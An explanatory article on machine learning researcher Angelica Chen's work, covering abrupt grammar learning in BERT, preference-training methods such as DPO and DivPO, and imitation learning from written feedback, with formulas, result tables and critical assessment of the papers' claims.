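# Angelica Chen on phase transitions in training and learning from language feedback

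## Angelica Chen's career and the background to her research

Angelica Chen is a machine learning researcher who studies how language models learn. She did doctoral work at New York University (NYU) under the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho. Her papers range from reading tests to protein design, but three questions recur: how abilities appear while a model trains, how a model can learn from criticism written in ordinary language, and how training on human preferences changes a model. The last two concern methods that developers use to make models behave as people want, a problem researchers call AI alignment. The first is less closely related to alignment, but the answer affects how much anyone can conclude from tests on a finished model.

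### Career

Chen studied computer science at Princeton. Her undergraduate thesis used neural networks to predict depression and suicidality from social media activity, and it won a prize for outstanding computer science theses. NYU Center for Data Science's *People* page lists Sebastian Seung as the thesis supervisor. She then worked as a software engineer at Google in New York, where she researched semantic parsing, which converts ordinary sentences into formal queries that a computer can run. The earliest entry on her page in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, is a 2019 paper on semantic parsing with Peter Shaw and three others.

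At NYU, Chen joined the Machine Learning for Language group in the Center for Data Science. The center's profile lists Cho and Samuel Bowman as her advisers, but her own homepage lists only Cho. Her homepage also lists two periods as a student researcher at Google. From June to December 2021, she worked at Google Research on software that detects "um"s and false starts while a person is still speaking. From June 2022 to March 2023, she used language models to design neural networks at Google Brain, which led to the paper *EvoPrompting*. The speaker biography for her 2024 conference talk, *Misleading Endpoints*, lists "Google DeepMind" among her past internships. This presumably refers to her time at Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023.

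The evidence for her next two posts comes from the affiliation lines on papers, which give no job titles or dates. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) lists her affiliations as NYU and Prescient Design, a machine learning group at the biotechnology company Genentech. Chen and her colleagues tested language models on artificial problems that imitate protein design, and found that the models could match or beat a specialised program on problems of medium difficulty, though they needed more computation. In 2025 her second affiliation changes to Meta on two papers by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, *Diverse Preference Optimization* and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The latter specifies FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

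Little is documented about her career after that. A third-party profile lists an upcoming post at Google DeepMind, but Chen's homepage doesn't mention it and still describes her as a PhD student. That description is probably out of date, because by June 2026 the NYU Center for Data Science no longer listed her on its *PhD Students* page. Its *PhD Alumni* page didn't list her in November 2025 either, so the date of her doctorate and the title of her dissertation remain unconfirmed.

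### Authorship, and where her views appear

In machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work. Chen is first author of *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, on how grammar appears during training, and of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* and *EvoPrompting*. She shares first authorship with Jérémy Scheurer on *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the journal paper on a method called imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), with Samuel Stanton on the protein-design work, and with Jack Lanchantin on the second Meta paper.

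Chen also worked on projects that other researchers led. Michael Hu led *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, and Tomasz Korbak led *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Alicia Parrish led BBQ, a hand-built set of questions that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and Chen was its second author. Chen was sixth of eleven authors on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and she co-wrote two papers on debate as a way of checking AI systems.

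She has given at least two solo talks, both in 2024 and both about training. In *Misleading Endpoints*, Chen (2024) criticised evaluating only the final or best version of a model. She argued that two models may reach similar final scores by different routes, so a researcher who looks only at the end can draw false conclusions about what the model learned. Her October seminar at NYU, *Understanding LLM Training* (Chen, 2024), had the same abstract. Neither talk is about the risks of AI. The alignment institute FAR.AI lists Chen's 2023 papers on language feedback under "Alignment" on its *Angelica Chen* page, but those papers have seven or eight authors each, and nobody outside the group can tell how much of their joint position on alignment is Chen's own.

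### How a language model trains

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The models behind chat assistants do this from left to right: given the words so far, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\pi(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t} \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

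where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "dog" 0.02 after "the", and "barked" 0.05 after "the dog". The sentence "the dog barked" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in ten thousand. For a paragraph the figure is minute, so researchers work with its logarithm and mostly care about comparisons: which of two answers does the model make more probable?

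Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, about 4.6 if it was 0.01, and zero if it was 1. The training program computes the loss on a batch of text, slightly adjusts the model's millions or billions of internal numbers to lower it, and moves on to the next batch.

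Developers first train a model on an enormous general collection of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a smaller set with a particular purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If a run saves one every thousand steps, researchers can test them in sequence to see how the model changed. Chen complains that most studies examine only the last checkpoint. Her slides include a case in which some training runs took thousands more passes through the data than others but ended with the same loss on held-out examples, a difference that the last checkpoint alone would not reveal.

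Much of Chen's work on training uses an older design, the masked language model (MLM), of which Google's BERT is the best-known example. During training, some of the words in a text are hidden, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. To favour "are" over "is" in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the model has to connect the gap with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". Attention heads are the parts of the network that can make such connections. For each word, a head computes weights over the other words and passes along information in proportion to those weights. The standard small version of BERT has 144 heads. A researcher can read the weights at any checkpoint to see whether a head has begun to link a verb with its subject.

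### Training on preferences

Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question can be a rude or false answer. The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses to prompts. If people keep choosing answers that address the question over evasive ones, the reward model learns to score direct answers higher, even on prompts that no person has judged. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

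The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a language model that trains against it for long enough can end up with outputs that score well and read badly. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, the reference model. The quantity to be minimised is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\,] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

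where $r$ is the reward for response $\mathbf{y}$ to prompt $\mathbf{x}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the new model does the same, the divergence is zero. At 90% and 10% it is about 0.37, and if all the probability goes to one answer it reaches 0.69.

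The optimal solution depends heavily on $\beta$. It multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up with 73% of the probability when $\beta$ is 1 and more than 99.99% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, aims at the same solution but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

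All of this assumes that people can tell which response is better. They usually can for a restaurant recommendation, but a quick choice may be of little use when they compare two summaries of a novel they haven't read, or two long programs, one of which has a subtle bug. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to check. QuALITY, the debate papers and some of the work on written feedback are part of the research on this problem.

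### The papers from Meta

As a side effect of the arithmetic of $\beta$, chatbots asked for several stories tend to write similar ones. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. More than one in ten of the people were called Astrid. Making the model's word choice more random did not solve the problem, because quality fell sharply.

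They explain that maximizing reward alone does not keep a model's answers varied. If ten answers earn the same reward, a model that puts all its probability on one of them scores as well as a model that spreads it over all ten. The KL penalty helps, but a strong one also keeps the model close to a reference model that is less well aligned with human preferences.

Their method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss but changes which pairs of responses it is applied to. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of responses and a reward function scores them. Ordinary DPO would use the best response as the preferred example and the worst as the rejected one. DivPO instead uses the most unusual of the good responses and the most typical of the bad ones. A threshold determines which responses count as good or bad. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 20%, responses scoring 8 or more are good and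 those scoring 2 or less are bad. At a threshold of 0%, DivPO is the same as DPO. They tried three ways to measure how unusual a response is, using its probability under the model itself, how rare its words are, and another language model's rating.

When DivPO and DPO both trained on fresh outputs, DivPO's invented people had attributes up to 45.6% more diverse, with better quality scores. In a second task, which asked for five keywords for a story with a given title, diversity rose by as much as 74.6%, and win rates (how often a judge prefers a model's output to a rival's) were close to those of the standard methods. These tests are narrow. The first has a single prompt, and one of the training criteria, word frequency, is very close to what the evaluation counts. But the probability criterion did about as well without counting words, which makes it less likely that the method merely learned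 to score well on the test. It is harder to tell whether DivPO would keep long stories varied, partly because there is no agreed way to measure variety in them.

Ordinary DPO lost more variety when it trained on fresh outputs than when it trained on a fixed set. The second Meta paper examines how that distinction affects quality. In offline training, the model generates all its responses before training begins. In online training, the latest version of the model generates new ones at every step, which is slower because generation and training must wait for each other. Lanchantin and colleagues tested both, along with intermediate settings in which the copy that generates responses gets the newest weights only every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also tested GRPO, an online method that scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

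Offline DPO was clearly the weakest method. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the Llama model got 47.4% right before this training and 53.7% after offline DPO. Updating every 100 steps gave 58.9%, fully online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%, differences within the margin of error. The gap was wider on open-ended requests. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate on the AlpacaEval test was 53.2% for offline DPO, 81.6% with an update every ten steps and 83.1% for fully online DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online win rate was only 60.1%, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact win rates. All the runs started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. For that model, most of the benefit of online training seems to come from using reasonably recent practice responses, even if they aren't from the latest version.

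## How grammar appears abruptly during training

Two years before the Meta papers on the last stage of training, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied the first stage in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT, the masked language model, from scratch and watched how it learned English grammar. Some of its attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, and soon afterwards the model got much better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. They then interfered with those heads during training to test whether the first change caused the second. Chen and colleagues presented the work as a spotlight poster at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

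### Grammar inside and outside the model

In the paper's main example, BERT has to predict the word "nests". The most useful nearby words are likely to be "builds", the verb that takes "nests" as its object, and "ugly", the adjective that describes it. One attention head may specialise in linking nouns to their adjectives while another links them to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation Syntactic Attention Structure (SAS). It develops during ordinary training without anyone programming it in.

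To measure SAS, they compared attention weights with a grammatical analysis of 1,000 documents from the Wall Street Journal. For each word, they treated the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it as the head's prediction of its grammatical partner. They did this for every head, then kept only the most accurate head for each type of relation, such as verb and object. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of predictions that are correct. Because the researchers supply the type of relation, a high UAS shows that specialised heads exist, but not that the model could analyse a sentence unaided.

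UAS describes the inside of the model. The researchers tested its behaviour with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT doesn't predict words from left to right, so it doesn't directly give a probability for a whole sentence. The researchers hid each word in turn and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the hidden words. The model passes if the correct sentence gets the higher total. Guessing would give 50%.

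They also needed a definition of "abruptly". For a measurement $f$ and an interval of $\Delta$ training steps, the break is the time $t$ at which the curve bends upwards most sharply:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \; [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)].$$

The first bracket is the gain just after $t$ and the second is the gain just before it. As a made-up example, suppose UAS is 0.20 at step 15,000, 0.22 at 20,000, 0.50 at 25,000 and 0.52 at 30,000, and $\Delta$ is 5,000. At step 20,000 the formula gives 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26, and at 25,000 it gives 0.02 − 0.28 = −0.26. The break is therefore at 20,000, where the rise begins. The formula can date a jump, but it returns a break for any curve, even a fairly smooth one, so readers have to look at the curves to tell whether there was a jump.

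### The order of events

In all three runs, which differed only in their random seed (the number that sets a model's starting state and other random parts of training), the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS rose sharply at the start of this drop, which Chen and colleagues call the structure onset, and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and then BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply, which they call the capabilities onset. Public checkpoints from five other BERT runs are compatible with this sequence, but they are too far apart to show the spike in UAS.

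The model also became more complex between the structure onset and the capabilities onset. The researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of its representations, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary from text to text. This fell for most of training, as expected if the model were finding more compact descriptions of language, but rose between the two onsets. They interpret the rise as a brief phase of memorization, in which the model takes in information quickly before compressing it again. A second measure, based on the gradient of the loss, also rose sharply at this point. However, the overall size of the weights grew throughout training, so the interpretation depends partly on the choice of measure.

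### Are sudden abilities real?

Sudden jumps in ability were already controversial. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors argued that many of them resulted from scoring methods that make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-word answer only if every word is right. If its chance of getting each word right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting credit rises from 0.1% to 35%.

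UAS and BLiMP accuracy have the same weakness, since both score each guess or sentence pair as either right or wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore tried continuous measures, replacing UAS with the attention weight between grammatical partners and BLiMP accuracy with $p/(p+\bar{p})$, where $p$ is the probability for the correct sentence and $\bar{p}$ the probability for the incorrect one. Both measures still jumped. The jumps also remained when the researchers measured progress by how far the model's weights had moved instead of by the number of steps, so a sudden increase in the size of each step is an unlikely explanation.

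That settles the matter reasonably well for changes within a single training run, but much of the dispute is about comparisons between models of different sizes, where chance plays a larger part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes the models fell into two groups: some could add numbers longer than any they had trained on, and others failed. The share of successes mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size may therefore see a sudden jump in ability when only the chance of success has changed. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the difference between them was real.

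They found a similar split in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some runs learned to answer in the required format, while others' scores stayed near zero. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Naomi Saphra, the last author of Chen's *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, co-wrote both papers, so neither is fully independent of Chen's work.

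### Suppressing and promoting SAS

Even if both jumps are real, the first need not cause the second. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$. For each such pair of words, $\gamma$ is the sum of the largest attention weights that any head gives in each direction. If $\lambda$ is positive, the added term, called a regularizer, raises the loss when attention between related words is strong, so training suppresses SAS. If $\lambda$ is negative, training promotes it.

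Each training step used 256 texts of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps amount to about 13 billion tokens. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
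| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When SAS was suppressed throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared and the model did worse on grammar. Promoting SAS helped early in training but then did lasting harm. A loss of 1.77 corresponds to a typical probability of 17% for the hidden word, and a loss of 2.39 to 9%.

Chen and colleagues explain this by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first, sometimes at the expense of better ones. They argue that SAS must be fairly simple, since people can recognise and understand it. In the model with SAS suppressed, loss began to drop at about 6,000 steps, well before the steep drop in ordinary BERT. Its predictions improved first where it had a long stretch of surrounding text, and its attention went to a few words that weren't necessarily close by. The researchers infer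 that it was using the general content of a passage, as a reader might guess "lava" from an earlier mention of a volcano. They call this competing approach the alternative strategy, but concede that attention weights are weak evidence of what a model relies on.

If SAS displaces something useful, delaying it might give the model the benefits of both. Suppressing SAS for 3,000 steps slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps, and SAS then developed sooner and more strongly than usual. When the researchers lifted the suppression well after the transition at 6,000 steps, SAS never rose abruptly, but the damage was limited. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models on every overall measure. These models were still the worst when the researchers compared models exactly 50,000 steps after lifting the suppression, so the difference wasn't just due to less recovery time.

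Their explanation is that a model is fragile while it reorganises itself, and that changing the training objective then can disrupt its learning. Perhaps a model interrupted partway has moved too far towards the alternative strategy to develop SAS, but not far enough to benefit fully from that strategy. The experiments show the damage but don't identify its mechanism.

### How far the causal claim goes

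In the same paper, UAS did not correlate with either the loss or BLiMP accuracy across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their seeds. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that SAS produces grammatical ability, since one might expect models with more SAS to do better. One possible explanation is that a model needs a certain amount of SAS and gains nothing from more. This is consistent with what happened when the researchers promoted SAS, as grammatical ability began to rise sharply before SAS had finished rising.

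The regularizer may also disturb more than SAS. "Builds" and "nests" are related in meaning as well as in grammar, and a penalty on attention between them makes it harder for the model to use either connection. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause could be a closely related structure. Their best reply is that grammatical ability consistently came after SAS, even when they changed when SAS appeared. This is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't separate SAS from anything that always accompanies it.

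The abstract calls SAS "necessary" for grammatical capabilities, which is a little too strong. The suppressed model still got 67% of the sentence pairs right, well above chance, and according to the paper's conclusion, a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. By 300,000 steps, the benefit of brief suppression over ordinary BERT was no longer statistically significant, so the experiment shows that brief suppression speeds up learning but not that it produces a better final model.

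Chen and colleagues also suggest that such jumps might vanish with a better architecture and optimizer. Their evidence includes a companion study, *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road: Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023). In it, Hu, Chen and colleagues trained several kinds of network 40 times each with different seeds and recorded 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size. They then used a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into a few recurring states, to map the routes that training took.

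One task was addition with remainders, on which networks often show "grokking": they memorise the training examples and only much later get new ones right. Some runs went almost directly to the solution, while others entered what Hu and colleagues call detour states and reached it thousands of passes through the data later. Their main result is that these detours depend on the training set-up. Changes that stabilise training, such as adding normalisation layers, greatly shortened the delay between memorising and generalising. When the researchers removed stabilising features from an image classifier whose 40 runs had all followed the same route, its runs began to diverge. A sudden or late jump may therefore reflect the training method as much as the ability.

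### The case for studying a model's history

Despite these limits, the experiments address whether a model needs its grammatical heads, including while it is learning, which tests on a finished model leave open. Chen and colleagues compare the heads to biological traits that may not serve a current purpose. The human chin may be a by-product of other changes, and the tailbone is a remnant of something that was once useful. Similarly, finding grammatical heads in a finished model doesn't show whether the model needs them. Removing the heads is a better test, but it can also mislead, because the rest of the network may have become so entangled with them that it breaks even if it never relied on them for grammar. Removal also doesn't show whether the model needed the heads in order to learn. Chen and colleagues therefore record when a structure appears and intervene while it is forming.

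### Abrupt learning in later models

BERT is a small model from 2018. Later studies of generative models, which process text from left to right, support the link between attention and abilities that appear suddenly, but most of those models are also small.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, used a task for which the ideal attention pattern is known. Given a list of numbers, a tiny network must copy the first, then give the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17, so 3, 5, 16 becomes 3, 8, 4. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network could copy the first number but then tended to repeat itself, and its internal representations of different positions became almost identical. Meanwhile, its attention gradually shifted towards the right positions. Multiplying the attention on those positions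 by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing it lengthened the plateau. Starting training with the attention layer from the fully trained network removed the plateau, but starting with other trained parts did not.

This is cleaner causal evidence than the BERT experiment provides, because the researchers knew exactly which attention links were needed, but it comes from a setting much further from language. Gopalani and Hu also found the near-identical representations early in the training of real language models, including the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but they did not test whether attention was the bottleneck in those models.

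Baherwani, Zixi Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied abrupt gains in Pythia, a family of generative models with public checkpoints, using models of up to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer jumped from one checkpoint to the next. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing ability. But the jumps came at very different times in runs with different seeds, and some of the smallest models never showed them. The timing was much more consistent across Angelica Chen's three BERT runs, which may be due to grammar, BERT or the small sample.

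The closest follow-up on grammar is *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, by Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026). They trained generative models of 35 to 130 million parameters and divided BLiMP pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. As the models began to generalize, attention from the key word to the relevant earlier word grew in a few heads. This resembles SAS, but the researchers did not intervene on those heads, and they had selected patterns on which a delay would be measurable.

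Such events can occur even when the overall loss is smooth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) applied the same formula for a break to individual examples and to particular directions of change in the weights. In a generative model with 40 million parameters, they found separate jumps for several grammatical constructions at times when the ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual. The visible drop in BERT may therefore be an unusually large case of something common. None of these studies tested suppressing SAS while training a large generative model, as Chen did with BERT.

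### Early warning and intervention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* draws lessons for interpretability and training methods. Others have inferred what its findings imply for dangerous abilities. Barez and colleagues point out that if an ability can appear after a little more training, tests on earlier checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. If an internal structure forms before the ability, as SAS did in BERT, developers could in principle monitor for that structure as an early warning.

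There is some evidence that the emergence of simple abilities can be predicted. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines copying in five sets of Pythia checkpoints. After about one billion tokens, heads that attend to the previous word, a known building block of copying, had reached about ten times their baseline strength. The copying ability was still close to zero, but it had risen sharply by the next measurement. In four of the five sets, this signal came earlier than the best warning from the loss. Other abilities may emerge without such a signal. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), which covers Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, reports no advance signal for seven standard benchmarks and attributes this to the tasks being easy for models of that size.

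Knowing what to look for is harder. Chen and her colleagues could compare BERT's attention weights with grammatical relations that linguists had already described. Nobody has a comparable description of what deception, for example, would look like inside a model. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence for early warning comes from studying a finished mechanism and then tracing it back through saved checkpoints.

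Intervening would be even harder. If the BERT results carry over, which is uncertain, blocking a structure might leave part of the ability intact, as it did for grammar, and a badly timed change could damage the whole model. In the largest-scale example that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers instead filtered the training data, removing material related to biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. No published system yet monitors a large training run, intervenes when a warning appears and then checks that the ability stays absent.

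## Training on written feedback and the limits of human judgement

Chen's BERT experiments changed what a model learned by penalising part of its internal structure. Developers more often train models on judgements of their outputs. In RLHF, each choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. If a person prefers one summary to another, that choice doesn't show whether the reason was accuracy, length or tone, and many more comparisons are needed to work it out. A written criticism such as "this leaves out that she had already paid" identifies the fault and implies how to fix it.

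Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) is a way to train on such criticisms. Chen and her colleagues developed it in a pilot in 2022, two larger studies in 2023 and a joint journal paper in 2024.

### How ILF works

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the beginner's programming task of adding up the three smallest positive numbers in a list.

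1. The model writes a program. In the example, it sorts the list and adds up the first three numbers. For 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 7 this gives 37, which is right. For −5, 0, 3, 4 and 8 it would give −2 instead of 15.
2. A person criticises the program: it finds the three smallest numbers, not the three smallest positive ones, and needs to ignore negatives and zero.
3. A second model, the refiner, reads the task, the faulty program and the criticism, and writes a corrected version, called a refinement. Here the correction is one extra line that drops every number not above zero.
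4. The refinement has to pass unit tests, which compare its answers with known correct ones. Refinements that fail are discarded.
5. The original model trains on the task description paired with a successful refinement.

The last step leaves out the criticism and the faulty program, so the finished model needs no feedback when someone uses it.

The mathematical justification starts from an ideal distribution of outputs, in which better outputs are more probable:

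$$\pi^*_t(x_1) \propto \exp(\beta R(x_1, t)).$$

Here $x_1$ is an output for task $t$ and $R$ is its reward. For code, $R$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, so a passing program is $\exp(\beta)$ times as probable as a failing one, or about 22,000 times if $\beta$ is 10. A larger $\beta$ therefore increases the influence of the reward, whereas in the RLHF formula a larger $\beta$ reduced it.

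Ideally, training would draw programs from this distribution and make the model more likely to write them, but that would require a supply of good programs in the first place. ILF instead uses programs produced by criticism, refinement and testing. Each program needs a weight to correct for the difference between this substitute and the ideal distribution. The weight depends on how likely the whole procedure was to produce that program, including how likely a person was to write that particular criticism, which nobody can calculate. The researchers assume that this probability is about the same for every refinement. They also make $\beta$ very large, so that only the best refinement for each task counts. The method then becomes ordinary fine-tuning on good refinements. The derivation makes this method plausible, but because it relies on the assumption about probabilities, it doesn't guarantee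 that the model approaches the ideal.

### Results on code

Chen and her colleagues tested ILF on CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, using 974 short Python tasks. The model wrote 30 programs for each task, and for about a third of the tasks all 30 failed. For these tasks, paid annotators chose a faulty program that looked easy to fix, criticised it and repaired it with as few edits as possible. The criticism had to explain what was wrong and how to fix it, without giving whole lines of code.

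At first, only 2% of CodeGen's refinements passed the tests when it received the right criticism, compared with 0.4% when it received criticism of some other program. Fine-tuning a copy on 44 human repairs raised the figure to 19%. The researchers then gave this copy criticisms for 128 other tasks. It solved 78 of them at least once in 30 attempts, and the researchers trained the final model on one correct refinement for each solved task.

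The table shows the results on 100 separate tasks. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does.

| Training data for CodeGen | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements based on human criticism (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
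| Criticism and refinements by InstructGPT, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| Criticism and refinements by InstructGPT, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

A gain of ten points from 78 training examples is impressive. But with only 100 test tasks, the three-point lead over human-written repairs could easily be chance. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) highlight the rise from 22% to 36% in the abstract of the journal version, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. That comparison exaggerates ILF's benefit, because the 22% comes from a model that fine-tuning had made slightly worse.

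The method also used 172 pieces of feedback, not the 122 that the researchers state. Their total includes 44 pieces used to train the refiner and 78 that led to correct refinements, but omits the 50 written for tasks that the refiner never solved. An annotation, including the repair, cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average, so the omitted ones cost more than $1,000.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, was a much worse critic than the annotators. In a sample of 50 criticisms, it found nothing to fix 14% of the time, although every program had failed its tests, and 8% of its criticisms were irrelevant. Annotators addressed 1.8 bugs per criticism on average, and InstructGPT addressed 1.1. The table doesn't isolate the effect of this difference, because InstructGPT also wrote the refinements. In an experiment in the journal version, CodeGen's pass@1 was 34% when GPT-3.5 wrote refinements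 from human criticism and 32% when GPT-4 did. Changing the refiner made little difference, which suggests that the quality of the criticism matters more. It also means that developers don't have to train their own refiner.

### Results on summaries

The pilot study had suggested that less feedback was enough. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) reported that 100 pieces of feedback brought GPT-3's summaries to roughly human level. The researchers wrote this feedback themselves and often stated what the new summary should include. They then used a model that represents texts as lists of numbers to select the refinement closest in meaning to the feedback.

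This did not carry over to feedback from other people. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, paid annotators to name the most important shortcoming in each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. With 100 of these criticisms, ILF did worse than FeedME, the OpenAI model that had written the initial summaries. Selecting refinements by similarity to the feedback was no better than selecting them at random. The standard of comparison was also higher than in the pilot, which had used summaries taken from Reddit. This study used the annotators' own summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit ones 72% of the time.

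Unit tests can't check summaries, so the researchers prompted FeedME to judge whether each of five refinements incorporated the feedback, and kept the one with the highest probability of "Yes". This method beat choosing a refinement at random 56% of the time. Picking the longest refinement did so 65% of the time, so the evaluators may partly have been rewarding length.

After training on 5,000 refinements, GPT-3 had a win rate of 31.3% against human summaries. Training on the human summaries gave 28.9%, and training on FeedME's initial summaries gave 27.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead over training on human summaries is weak evidence by itself. However, ILF was also level or ahead with smaller training sets.

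The researchers trained a reward model on choices between pairs of summaries and had it pick the best of 64 that FeedME wrote for each post. This beat every fine-tuned model, including the one trained with ILF alone, but it required writing 64 summaries to deliver one. Picking the best of 64 from the ILF model gave a win rate of 50.8%, about even with human-written summaries. That figure comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries, so it is only roughly comparable with 31.3%. Still, written feedback and choices between pairs seem to complement each other.

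The criticism accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers told FeedME to improve a summary without saying what was wrong, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. Adding the criticism raised this to 63.9%, and selecting the best of five refinements raised it to 69.1%. Asking for another attempt therefore produced about half of the total gain over 50%.

In the journal version, Chen and colleagues put both studies into one mathematical framework and acknowledge what they have not tested. All the outputs were short, and each task needed its own scoring method. In early experiments with several rounds of ILF, the model sometimes forgot earlier feedback.

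### Why refinements might work

Surprisingly, CodeGen learned more from corrected versions of its own mistakes than from the dataset's correct solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the refinements were closer to what the model would have written itself. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and found more high-perplexity programs among the dataset's solutions than among the refinements. They infer that training on refinements changes the model less, but they did not measure the change.

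Scheurer and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far different kinds of training on summaries moved GPT-3 from its starting point. ILF moved the model further than training on human summaries did, although they had expected it to cause a smaller shift. Training on the initial summaries moved the model least.

The two findings can both be true. Before training, the refinements were also more predictable to GPT-3 than the human summaries were. The model then learned to imitate the refinements more closely, perhaps because their style was more uniform, and a model that fully adopts a new style can change a lot. The evidence therefore supports the claim that refinements are easy to learn from, but not that training on them leaves the model mostly unchanged. Earlier research on reward models linked larger changes to undesirable behaviour, and Scheurer and colleagues leave open whether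 the same is true of ILF.

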